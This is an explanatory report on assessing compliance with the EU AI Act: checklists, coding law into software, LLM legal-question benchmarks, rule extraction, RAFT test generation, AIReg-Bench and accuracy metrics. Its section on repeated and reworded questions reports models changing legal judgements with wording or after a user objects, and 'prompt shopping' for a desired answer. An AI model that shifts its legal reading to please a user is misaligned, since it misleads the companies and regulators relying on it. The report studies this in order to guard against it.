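*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the duties for high-risk systems in general. Its mapping, revised in April 2026, has eleven groups of requirements. Seven follow the principles in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI. The other four cover quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, which those principles only partly address. The eleven groups contain 48 sub-requirements, to which the paper assigns 66 checks.

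They labelled each check as a control or a test and gave it one or more of four targets: the data, the model, the company's processes, or the final product. They kept the targets broad so that lawyers, auditors and engineers could all use them. Counting their labels gives 53 controls and 13 tests.

| Group | Sub-requirements | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 7 | 0 |
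| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 4 | 0 |

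Each check has a source, and most of the sources are not legally binding. The non-binding ones include ISO and IEC standards, an audit manual from the professional association ISACA, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, web accessibility guidelines and the third draft of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The main binding source is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Buscemi and colleagues used because companies already have working procedures for it. Where these sources gave no method for verifying something, the team used well-cited research.

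The mapping is useful because two assessors who use it will at least look at the same things and can trace each check to a source. But even the tests have no pass marks, and several only check whether a company ran a test, such as red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail.

Accuracy gets little attention. The only test of it in the robustness group is calibration, which compares a model's confidence scores with its performance. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is wrong 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The documentation group, though, includes a check that the company has compiled evidence of performance.

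The oversight group has no tests. Its seven controls cover manual override, supervision, governance, consent, user preferences, opting in or out, and audit trails. None deals with automation bias, although Article 14 names it. The CV program could satisfy every control while its recruiters accepted every bad ranking. Some controls also go beyond Article 14, which doesn't require users to consent to the system or to be able to switch it off for themselves. Buscemi and colleagues describe the mapping as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive and encourage others to extend it, so an assessor could add a planted-error test without departing from their method.

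A case study applies the mapping to a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the internal networks of connected vehicles. The system analyses network traffic and flags suspicious patterns, and engineers can see why it raised an alarm. Some entries report completed work, such as running early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacking the system with artificial data. Other entries are still instructions, such as to monitor how traffic changes after software updates or to provide the detection rate. The case study shows that a team can fill in the mapping for a complicated product, but it gives no results from which to judge whether the product complies.

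The entry on manual override shows how easily the meaning can shift. It says that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions "during development", whereas Article 14(1) is about oversight while the system is in use. The first step of the procedure is also open to question. Buscemi and colleagues provisionally classify the system as high-risk, but the Act leaves most technical requirements for AI in type-approved vehicles to vehicle law, so Article 14 may not apply directly to this system.

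### How parts of a duty get lost

Mistakes in turning law into software can do great harm. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) cites Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find supposed welfare overpayments. Because of legal errors in the system, the government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

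In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues studied how such errors arise by giving 15 teams the same extract from US bankruptcy law. Nine teams consisted of one or two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that would tell people how the extract applied to their debts.

The extract covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so this part should have been easy, but only two of the 15 tools did it correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned whether a court might cancel a student loan.

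The law students generally understood the extract, but several never told the programmers what the tool should do for someone with more than one kind of debt, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing. In the successful mixed team, the law student learned how the software fitted together and wrote instructions in a form close to code. Six mixed teams are too few to show that adding a lawyer never helps, and the participants were students working for one afternoon, so an experienced company may do better. The practical lesson is to have lawyers write and check test cases as well as explain the law.

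The extract also contains an open term, "undue hardship". A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause such hardship, and the teams lost parts of this rule in several ways. The simplest kind of translation loss is omission. One programmer left the rule out, and the resulting tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

Other teams narrowed the rule to only some of the cases it covers. US courts use two standards for undue hardship, and half of the mixed teams built in only the stricter one. That disadvantages borrowers in regions where courts apply the more generous standard. A single fairness metric can narrow discrimination law in the same way.

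Open terms can also lead people to replace a judgement with an exact figure that the law doesn't contain. The stricter standard depends on whether a borrower could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan. Many of the law students replaced this test with the federal poverty line, which gave the programmers a clear income limit, but courts have cancelled the loans of many people with incomes above that line.

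Two of the programmer teams used a definition of "undue hardship" from disability law, where the term concerns employers. Noting the legal authority for each reading would probably have exposed this mistake. Still, 15 of the 19 programmers were willing to let a court use their tools to decide cases, while none of the six law students were.

### Assessing real systems

A translation can also assign a duty to the wrong party. This happened during the Grand Challenge, a competition at the University of St. Gallen on 18 and 19 July 2023, where twelve teams assessed real companies' AI products against the planned AI Act (University of St.Gallen, *International experts test the new EU law on artificial intelligence*). *Regulating AI to ensure Fundamental Human Rights* (Dinneen, Batura et al., 2023) reports that several providers expected their customers to understand the products' limits and arrange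 sufficient oversight, so they regarded their own duties under Articles 13 and 14 as fulfilled or inapplicable. An employer can train its recruiters, but it can't add a missing override function to the CV program.

Providers also interpreted risk too narrowly. The maker of a robot for public spaces saw no remaining risks because the robot could detect people and avoid hitting them. The maker hadn't considered that the robot might run over a pet or lose power in the path of an emergency vehicle. Another provider argued that a system containing a language model couldn't be biased against its users because it couldn't cause immediate physical harm. Mistakes this early affect every later requirement, because nobody will write a test for a risk the provider has dismissed.

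Dinneen and colleagues sometimes found the provisions hard to explain, even with legal and technical experts on the team. Providers struggled to understand what "record-keeping" meant, and the text barely specified what to log, in how much detail or for how long.

Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024), in *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act*, describe how their team prepared for six months and tried out its checklist on a consulting firm's product. In the competition, each provider gave a 30-minute presentation and an interview of about 15 minutes, with brief documentation in some cases. The team scored high-risk systems on each group of requirements from 1, "not initiated", to 5, "completed". These scores measure how far a company has got with its compliance work, so a provider could get a 5 for human oversight even if no one had observed a person overseeing the system.

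The team's written recommendations were closer to evaluation requirements. One was to build a pedestrian-detection test that paid particular attention to people with limited mobility and minority groups. Scantamburlo and colleagues concluded that companies can manage compliance if they fit it into existing procedures and involve experts. Dinneen and colleagues also found it feasible to assess and improve compliance. Both teams worked with the European Parliament's 2023 draft and had very little evidence to examine, so they could show that the questions were usable but not that the answers were correct.

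### Would two people write the same requirements?

In the experiment by Witt and colleagues in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants turned sections of Australia's Copyright Act into code. In the first week, each had up to 7.5 hours to independently code four sections that set out exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They first had to define terms, such as "the work is a computer program", and then combine them into if-then rules. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms before separately coding three other sections, which define copyright and its infringement.

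Before that meeting, the coders shared about 4% of their terms and none of their rules. One coder used a single term for the purpose of "research or study", while another split the same provision into at least eight. Some of the differences had no legal significance, because a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two without changing the law. Agreement rose considerably after the researchers standardised the wording and corrected faulty rules, but the coders still shared only 39% of their rules in the second week.

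*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a follow-up experiment, used many of the same sections with two groups of four participants from a university in Dhaka. The researchers trained them to identify terms by grammatical patterns, then mark obligations and permissions, and then write rules. The groups coded some sections while the researchers monitored them and others independently.

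| Agreement between coders | 2020: alone | 2020: after agreeing terms | Follow-up: independent | Follow-up: monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% | 46.8% | 88.9% |
| Terms, after adjustment | 39.6% | 84.9% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% | 18.1% | 86.7% |
| Rules, after adjustment | 16.9% | 38.7% | 37.5% | 97.3% |

The adjusted figures aren't fully comparable, because Witt and colleagues mainly tidied up the form of the code, while the later researchers matched terms and rules by meaning. Both experiments may also overstate the effect of help, because participants always coded the exceptions without it and the basic copyright provisions with it. If exceptions are harder to code, agreement on them would have been lower anyway. With only three coders in one study and two groups in the other, the exact percentages mean little. It's still reasonable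 for a company to agree on terms first, for instance on whether "override" includes changing a ranking or only ignoring it.

High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that every encoding is an interpretation, and that only provisions that have come before a court have an authoritative reading to compare it with. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) proposes comparing encoded rules with independent records of how real cases turned out. Earlier studies had mostly compared such rules with a government's own software, a calculator or other encodings.

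There is no record of real cases under Article 14 yet, but the maker of the CV program can ask two people to derive requirements from the article separately and compare the results before anyone builds a test. A disagreement may reveal an open term that both had taken for granted.

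## Using language models to read the law and judge compliance

A company that wants a second reading of Article 14 of the AI Act can give it to a large language model instead of another person and have a list of requirements within a minute. Companies can also use these models to answer questions about the Act, write test cases and judge whether a system's documentation shows compliance. Some of the mistakes the models make in these tasks are much harder to notice than others.

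| Job | Example for the CV program | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the law | Is the program high-risk? | A wrong "no" makes the company skip every high-risk duty, but a lawyer can check a single answer quickly |
| Extract duties | List what Article 14 requires of the provider | A missed duty produces no requirement and no test, so nothing later reveals the gap |
| Write formal rules or test cases | If a recruiter reverses a ranking, the new ranking takes effect | The error repeats in every case that the rule covers |
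| Judge compliance | Does the documentation show effective oversight? | A wrong pass puts a bad system on the market, while a wrong fail costs extra work |

### Answering questions about the AI Act

In 2026 the German company regenold held a competition to find out whether specialist assistants answer questions about the AI Act better than general models. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions to five specialist assistants and three general systems. Two of the general systems used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one with web search and the other with a retrieval tool that found five passages of the Act for each question. The third was an unnamed model with built-in web search.

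An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion the organisers had written for that question. Another model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgements they checked. In a harder round, each question came at the end of a long conversation. The user then objected that the answer might be wrong, and only the system's reply to that objection counted.

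| System | Fully correct | Fully correct after an objection | Exact references found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Unnamed search model | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
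| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI were the only specialists to beat all three general systems on the overall score, which combines eight measures, including brevity, tone and speed. On correctness alone, GPT-5.5 with retrieval was about as good as these two in the first round and slightly better after the objection. The two specialists were better at citing the law because they found more of the exact paragraphs, and Pharos Labs also added far fewer irrelevant ones. Tone did not indicate quality, since nearly all of the weakest assistant's answers sounded professional even though it failed to answer 37% of the questions fully correctly.

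Some of the marking is debatable. One question asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The organisers expected a clear "no", but the systems tested tended to answer "not necessarily" and failed in 45 of 48 judgements. A system with an Annex III use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the hedged answer is arguably better. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. Other failures were real omissions. When asked about a contractor that puts its own brand on an AI system for gas supply and then uses it, Pharos Labs' assistant gave the provider's duties but left out the deployer's.

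The questions also reflect the law as of 1 May 2026, before legislators amended it. One asks about Article 10(5), which has since been deleted, and another assumes that the Act still applies directly to machinery. An assistant that answered both correctly from the current text could lose marks.

Most of the published examples have answers that a careful reader can find in the Act. Finck (2026), in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, argues that no existing benchmark can show whether models perform doctrinal legal reasoning, the interpretive work at the core of a lawyer's job. The regenold questions appeared a few months later and do little to fill that gap. A model can find and correctly quote Article 15(1) without helping anyone decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for a CV program. Finck also points out a circularity. The Act requires high-risk AI used in the courts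 to be appropriately accurate, but nobody can work out what that means in practice without the missing benchmark.

### Repeating and rewording the question

A legal reading is of little use if it changes each time someone asks for it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models of the time 500 questions based on real court cases and asked which side should win. The models sometimes named different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as predictable as possible.

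Small changes in the wording of a question can change a language model's legal judgement. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 insurance disputes. They worded each question in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgement under all nine wordings. Some of these wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was *not* covered. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgement stayed the same for only a third of the disputes.

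The models in both studies are now old. The insurance study included GPT-2, from 2019, and its most advanced model was GPT-4. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would change its answer, but the same method is still an easy way to find out. Purushothama and colleagues also warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer. The maker of the CV program has that kind of interest whenever it asks a model whether a duty applies.

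Newer evidence is mixed. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, showed a chatbot changing its classification of a system from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The original answer was wrong, so the objection helped, but users who rely on a chatbot for legal advice can't be expected to know when to object. In the regenold competition, objections changed the best systems' scores only slightly and improved those of some weaker systems. But the objection used there didn't push for any particular answer, whereas a company that wants its product to escape the high-risk rules would argue for that result.

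Consistent answers can also mislead. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the US judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. Such a question assumes one correct answer exists. If a model always gives 95% as the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy, its consistency hides that the law leaves the choice open.

### Extracting duties and writing formal rules

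*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) tested rule extraction on the internal lending policy of Austria's Erste Bank. Claude Opus 4.8 read the policy's 90 paragraphs five times, each time picking out 34 to 36 rules that a loan application must follow. It found 37 different rules in total, 33 of them in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. The human coders of Australia's Copyright Act were much less consistent, but they also had to turn each provision into logic. Repeated runs can't reveal a rule that the model misses every time, so somebody still has to read the source.

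Models disagree more when they have to state how the conditions of a rule fit together. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine recent models write ten EU provisions as trees of conditions joined by terms such as "and" and "or". A program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs that shared enough concepts for a useful comparison differed on at least one case. The amount of structure two trees shared had almost no relation to the number of cases on which they differed.

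The models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, bans a system that infers people's race from their faces and that its maker sells to the police. The provision has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. Four models exempted any law enforcement use and classified the system as permitted. The other four also required that the data had been lawfully acquired, and classified the system as prohibited. Lawyers and campaigners argue about the same sentence, so comparing the models' answers identified a question that needs a human decision.

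Comparing models doesn't expose mistakes that they share. EU consumer law treats a contract term as not individually negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance. Two of the models mistook this typical case for the whole definition, so their trees agreed but wrongly left out the other ways a term can count as not individually negotiated.

People who review such rules can miss errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model from January 2024 translated four statements into code. People accepted three translations that were wrong. One rule, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude. The mistakes were found only during work on the paper. A newer model would probably translate better, but a reviewer could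 still overlook a mistake in code that runs without error messages.

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a common safeguard, in which a model drafts the rules and experts validate them. The experts' work would be easier if they reviewed concrete cases where two drafts give different results, as in Vernie and Grabmair's method, instead of pages of logic.

### Generating test cases with RAFT

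Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, go a step further and produce test cases for software. Their system, RAFT, first has three models (GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1) read regulations and earlier test cases. It combines their output into three aids:

- **A domain model** lists the kinds of things the rules concern, such as actions, prices and times, and how they relate. RAFT keeps an element if at least two of the three models propose it and groups the rest under "Others". This filters out things that only one model invented.
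- **A formal notation** fixes how to write a requirement, as an if-then statement built from those elements.
- **Testability constraints** define when a statement is fit for testing. It must be complete, use definite values, describe an action that a tester can carry out and a result that a tester can observe, and not conflict with other rules.

RAFT keeps all notation and constraints that any of the models proposes, because an omission would do more harm than an unnecessary entry.

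A model then writes each rule in the notation, and a grammar checker sends malformed statements back for correction. The model checks the statements against the testability constraints, fixes the failing statements it can and leaves the rest to an expert. Another tool turns the finished statements into test cases, including values on either side of a limit. For example, if a rule applies to trades of at least 10,000 shares, the tests could include orders for 9,999 and 10,000 shares.

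Xue and colleagues tested RAFT on the trading rules of six stock exchanges and compared its output with test cases used in the industry. They measured precision, the share of generated test cases that were correct, and recall, the share of the industry's test cases that RAFT found. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high. RAFT's average F1 was 91.7%, close to the 93.9% of three experienced testers. The same three models scored only 21.9% when they generated test cases directly from the regulations. RAFT took about 2.5 hours, including expert review, and the testers took 5.7. Its F1 was 92.7% on traffic rules and 94.3% on standards for power grids.

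None of these rules come from the AI Act, and most of the Act's duties would suit RAFT less well. RAFT rejected one bond-trading rule as untestable because the rule names a trading session without giving its hours. By that standard, it would also have to reject the Act's requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy". RAFT also relies on earlier test cases, and few exist for the Act. A duty with definite conditions, such as the two-person check of biometric matches in Article 14(5), would be more suitable.

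Even definite rules can change meaning in translation. A New York Stock Exchange rule defines a block of shares as at least 10,000 shares or shares with a market value of at least $200,000. RAFT's version replaced "market value" with "Price". Five thousand shares at $50 each are worth $250,000, so they count as a block, but a tester who read "Price" as the price per share would say they don't. Xue and colleagues say experts still need to review the output, especially where safety or legal rights are at stake.

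### Judging a system from its documentation

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge compliance with the AI Act as lawyers do. Since companies rarely publish their technical documentation, the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems across eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt covered one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. The team steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

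Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, assessed the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues describe this as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two annotators, one strict and one lenient, caused much of the disagreement. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786.

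Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the team compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. The results use four statistics:

- **Weighted kappa** measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large differences more. Here, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.
- **Rank correlation** shows how closely the model and the experts agree on the order of the excerpts, from least to most compliant.
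- **Bias** is the model's average score minus the experts', so a positive value means that the model is more lenient.
- **Mean error** is the average size of the difference, in either direction.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | -0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | -0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.242 | 0.475 |
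| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | -0.150 | 0.600 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | -0.108 | 0.625 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | -0.192 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.258 | 0.692 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | 0.742 | 0.775 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on 1.7%. GPT-4o had the second-highest rank correlation but scored almost half a point too high on average, so it could rank documents well and still pass too many of them. Prompting GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its other three measures.

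Much stronger models have since replaced all ten, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark also limits what a newer model's score could prove. For one credit-scoring excerpt, the experts' scores were 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that agrees with two experts gets full marks even though the third had a serious objection. Nor do the model's kappa of 0.863 and the experts' alpha of 0.651 show that the model is more reliable than the lawyers, because they are different statistics and a median is easier to match, since it smooths out individual quirks. A fairer comparison would measure how well each expert matches the median of the others.

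Real documentation is also harder to judge. It covers many articles at once, and whether a claim about accuracy holds may depend on a weakness described in the chapter on data. Human assessors can also question the company's staff, whereas these models saw one short text. Above all, the benchmark tests how well a model judges a description of a system. If the CV program's documentation claims that recruiters catch bad rankings, a model can find the claim adequate under Article 14 even though no recruiter has ever caught one. The results support using a model to decide which documents a lawyer should read first, but not using one to declare a system compliant.

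Voboril's study used real documents but checked them against a bank's policy, not the AI Act. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 11 loan applications against 36 extracted rules. It flagged 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy and found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked. It missed one exception because it couldn't determine whether conditions listed in the application belonged to the new loan or an old one. Unlike o3 mini, it tended to be too strict and raised some false alarms. An expert reviewed only selected findings, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The model could also answer that information was missing or that a person needed to decide, which is safer than allowing only pass or fail.

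Other designs rely less on the language model. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a system that applies fixed rules to a company's answers and supporting notes. If the company claims to have a measure but the notes contain words such as "roadmap" or "partially", the system can still record a gap. A language model explains each gap, handles ambiguous answers and finally removes gaps that other answers clearly resolve. This last step needs the closest human review, because the model could remove real gaps.

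### A protocol for using models

Suppose the maker of the CV program wants to know whether an on-screen warning about automation bias is enough to satisfy Article 14(4)(b). It could proceed as follows:

1. **Supply the text in force.** Each model receives the Act as amended in 2026, including the definitions, the recitals and any official guidance. The company notes the date of this version. Otherwise a model may rely on a deleted paragraph that it remembers from training.
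2. **Demand a pinpoint citation.** The model must name the paragraph and point and quote the words it relies on. "Article 14" alone is too vague. A person then opens the text and checks that it supports the answer.
3. **Use several models and wordings.** The company asks three models from different developers whether a warning is enough, whether it is insufficient, and what else the provider must do. Each question starts a new conversation and gives no hint of the answer the company would prefer.
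4. **Send disagreements to a lawyer.** The lawyer receives the competing answers and a concrete case on which they differ. The lawyer also checks a sample of unanimous answers, because models can share a mistake, and every answer that would release the company from a duty.
5. **Record who decided.** The record names the person responsible and gives the date, the chosen reading, the reasons and the rejected alternatives. It also lists the models, their versions and the exact questions. If a court or a new standard later contradicts the reading, the company can find every requirement and test that depends on it.

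## Choosing metrics, test data and pass marks

Once a provider has decided how to interpret Article 15(1), it still has to measure accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this work into four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them on representative data, and setting the pass mark. These technical choices also determine which errors matter most and who suffers from them. The paper's main example is melanoma detection, where the harm from each kind of error is easy to see.

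### What "accuracy" means in the Act

In statistics, accuracy is the share of correct answers. The Act uses the word more broadly but doesn't define it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which renewed the order to CEN and CENELEC, gives the clearest explanation. Accuracy there means a system's capability to "perform the task for which it has been designed", and statistical accuracy is only one possible metric for it. ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, had warned in early 2022 that the draft Act wrongly relied on accuracy metrics, which are often misleading.

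The Commission's reading comes from its instructions to the standards bodies, so a court could still read the word differently. But the broad reading fits the rest of the law. The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Providers must also explain why their metrics suit their system, which would be pointless if the law had already fixed the metrics.

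That duty to explain comes from the list of technical documentation in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, a web copy of the 2024 text. It covers the four choices unevenly:

| Choice | What the provider must document | Point in Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | The metrics used, and why they suit the system | 2(g), 4 |
| Balance | What the system is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs made to comply | 2(b) |
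| Measurement | Test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, and signed and dated test reports | 2(g) |
| Pass mark | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups | 3 |

No point explicitly requires providers to justify the pass mark, but Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, interprets point 3 in its non-binding accuracy guide (2025) as a duty to justify that performance is adequate for the intended purpose. Providers would be wise to follow that interpretation, since an authority that doubts the product will ask about the pass mark first. The 2026 amendments simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but a short file can still explain the choice of pass mark.

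### Choosing metrics

Suppose 100,000 people use a melanoma app and 200 of them have the disease. A program that always answers "healthy" is right about the other 99,800, so it is 99.8% accurate but misses all 200 cases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an Associated Press headline for the real app's 99.8%, which the headline gave as the accuracy rate "in ruling out cancer". That may mean the share of all-clears that are correct, but the always-"healthy" program also scores 99.8% on that metric.

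Its recall (the share of melanomas it finds) is 0%. Its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) is undefined because it never raises an alarm. The table compares it with two invented programs, a cautious one that raises the alarm readily and a selective one that does so only when the signs are strong.

| | Always "healthy" | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 | 190 | 120 |
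| Melanomas missed | 200 | 10 | 80 |
| False alarms | 0 | 380 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.61% | 99.89% |
| Recall | 0% | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| Precision | none | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 97.3% | 80.0% |

The cautious program has the lowest accuracy, below even the program that does nothing. Davenport's *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* gives a starker example, a cancer that affects 1% of people. A test that finds every case but also raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people has an error rate of 1.98%, almost twice the 1% error rate of always answering "no cancer".

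Balanced accuracy corrects for the rarity of the disease by averaging the share of sick people and the share of healthy people that the program classifies correctly. The cautious program ranks first on this metric. AUROC is another option if the program gives each mole a risk score and raises the alarm above some cut-off. It measures the chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless mole, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC can look too good when a disease is very rare, and it doesn't measure how many cancers the program misses at the cut-off used for patients.

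The choice of metric implies a view of how bad each error is. Accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, although a miss can be fatal and a false alarm usually means a week of worry and an appointment. A provider could make its view explicit by counting each miss as U false alarms. The cautious program, with 10 misses and 380 false alarms, then causes 10U + 380 units of harm, and the selective one, with 80 misses and 30 false alarms, causes 80U + 30. These are equal when U is 5, so the cautious program is better if a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the existence of such a number is itself an ethical assumption, since not everyone accepts that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. But a provider that refuses to name a number still implies one when it picks a program.

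AESIA recommends choosing metrics by the system's intended purpose and the risks in the provider's risk analysis, and its examples show how hard that is. In one, a system sorts complaints into true and false, and the main risk is that the system will treat a true complaint as false. The fictional provider chooses AUROC, which doesn't measure that risk at any particular cut-off, and sensibly adds a table of correct and incorrect answers of each kind. The provider also adds perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text and is poor evidence that the system can recognise a true complaint.

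AESIA's other example, a system for promoting employees, is closer to the CV program because both rank people. It uses discounted cumulative gain, which awards points for each suitable person and gives fewer points further down the list. In the usual formula, position k is worth 1/log₂(k + 1), so first place earns 1 point, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. A qualified applicant in 20th place earns the program 0.228 points and one in 21st place earns 0.224, though the recruiter will never see the applicant in 21st place. For this use, the share of qualified applicants who reach the top 20 would be a better metric.

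### Balancing several metrics

The cautious and selective programs could be the same model with different cut-offs. A lower cut-off finds more melanomas and raises more false alarms, so the provider has to decide how much precision to give up for recall. Many providers combine the two in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β set to 1, this is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A program that flagged all 100,000 people would have 100% recall and 0.2% precision. The ordinary average of those figures is about 50%, but the F1 score is only 0.4%. A higher β gives recall more influence, and in this example it reverses the ranking:

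| | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (β = 1) | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| F2 (β = 2) | 69.3% | 63.2% |

It is hard to choose a β that reflects a view about harm. When F2 is written in terms of counts, a miss has four times the weight of a false alarm in the denominator. A provider that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm might therefore pick F2, which favours the cautious program. But by the provider's own weighting, the cautious program causes more harm, with 4 × 10 + 380 = 420 units against 4 × 80 + 30 = 350 for the selective one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that an outsider would find it even harder to work out afterwards which values an F-score reflects.

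A weighted sum of the metrics is easier to read, though it becomes unwieldy with many metrics. The provider can instead set a separate pass mark for each metric, but it still has to decide how much each one matters. If the pass marks are 90% for recall and 30% for precision, the cautious program passes and the selective one fails. If both pass marks are 50%, the result is reversed.

Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people but doesn't explicitly require them for each metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply to metrics, because a combined score hides the provider's priorities from authorities and customers. The simplest solution is to publish the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears, so that anyone can calculate the metric they prefer.

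### Measuring on representative data

A score predicts performance in use only if the test cases are new to the model and resemble the cases it will be used on. AESIA advises providers not to use information from the test data when they adjust a model's settings, because doing so inflates the score. In its example on complaints, the provider computes a digital fingerprint from each complaint's text and uses it to ensure that no complaint appears in both the training and the test data. With melanoma data, the provider should also keep all photographs from the same patient together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, the test may partly measure how well the model recognises patients it was trained on.

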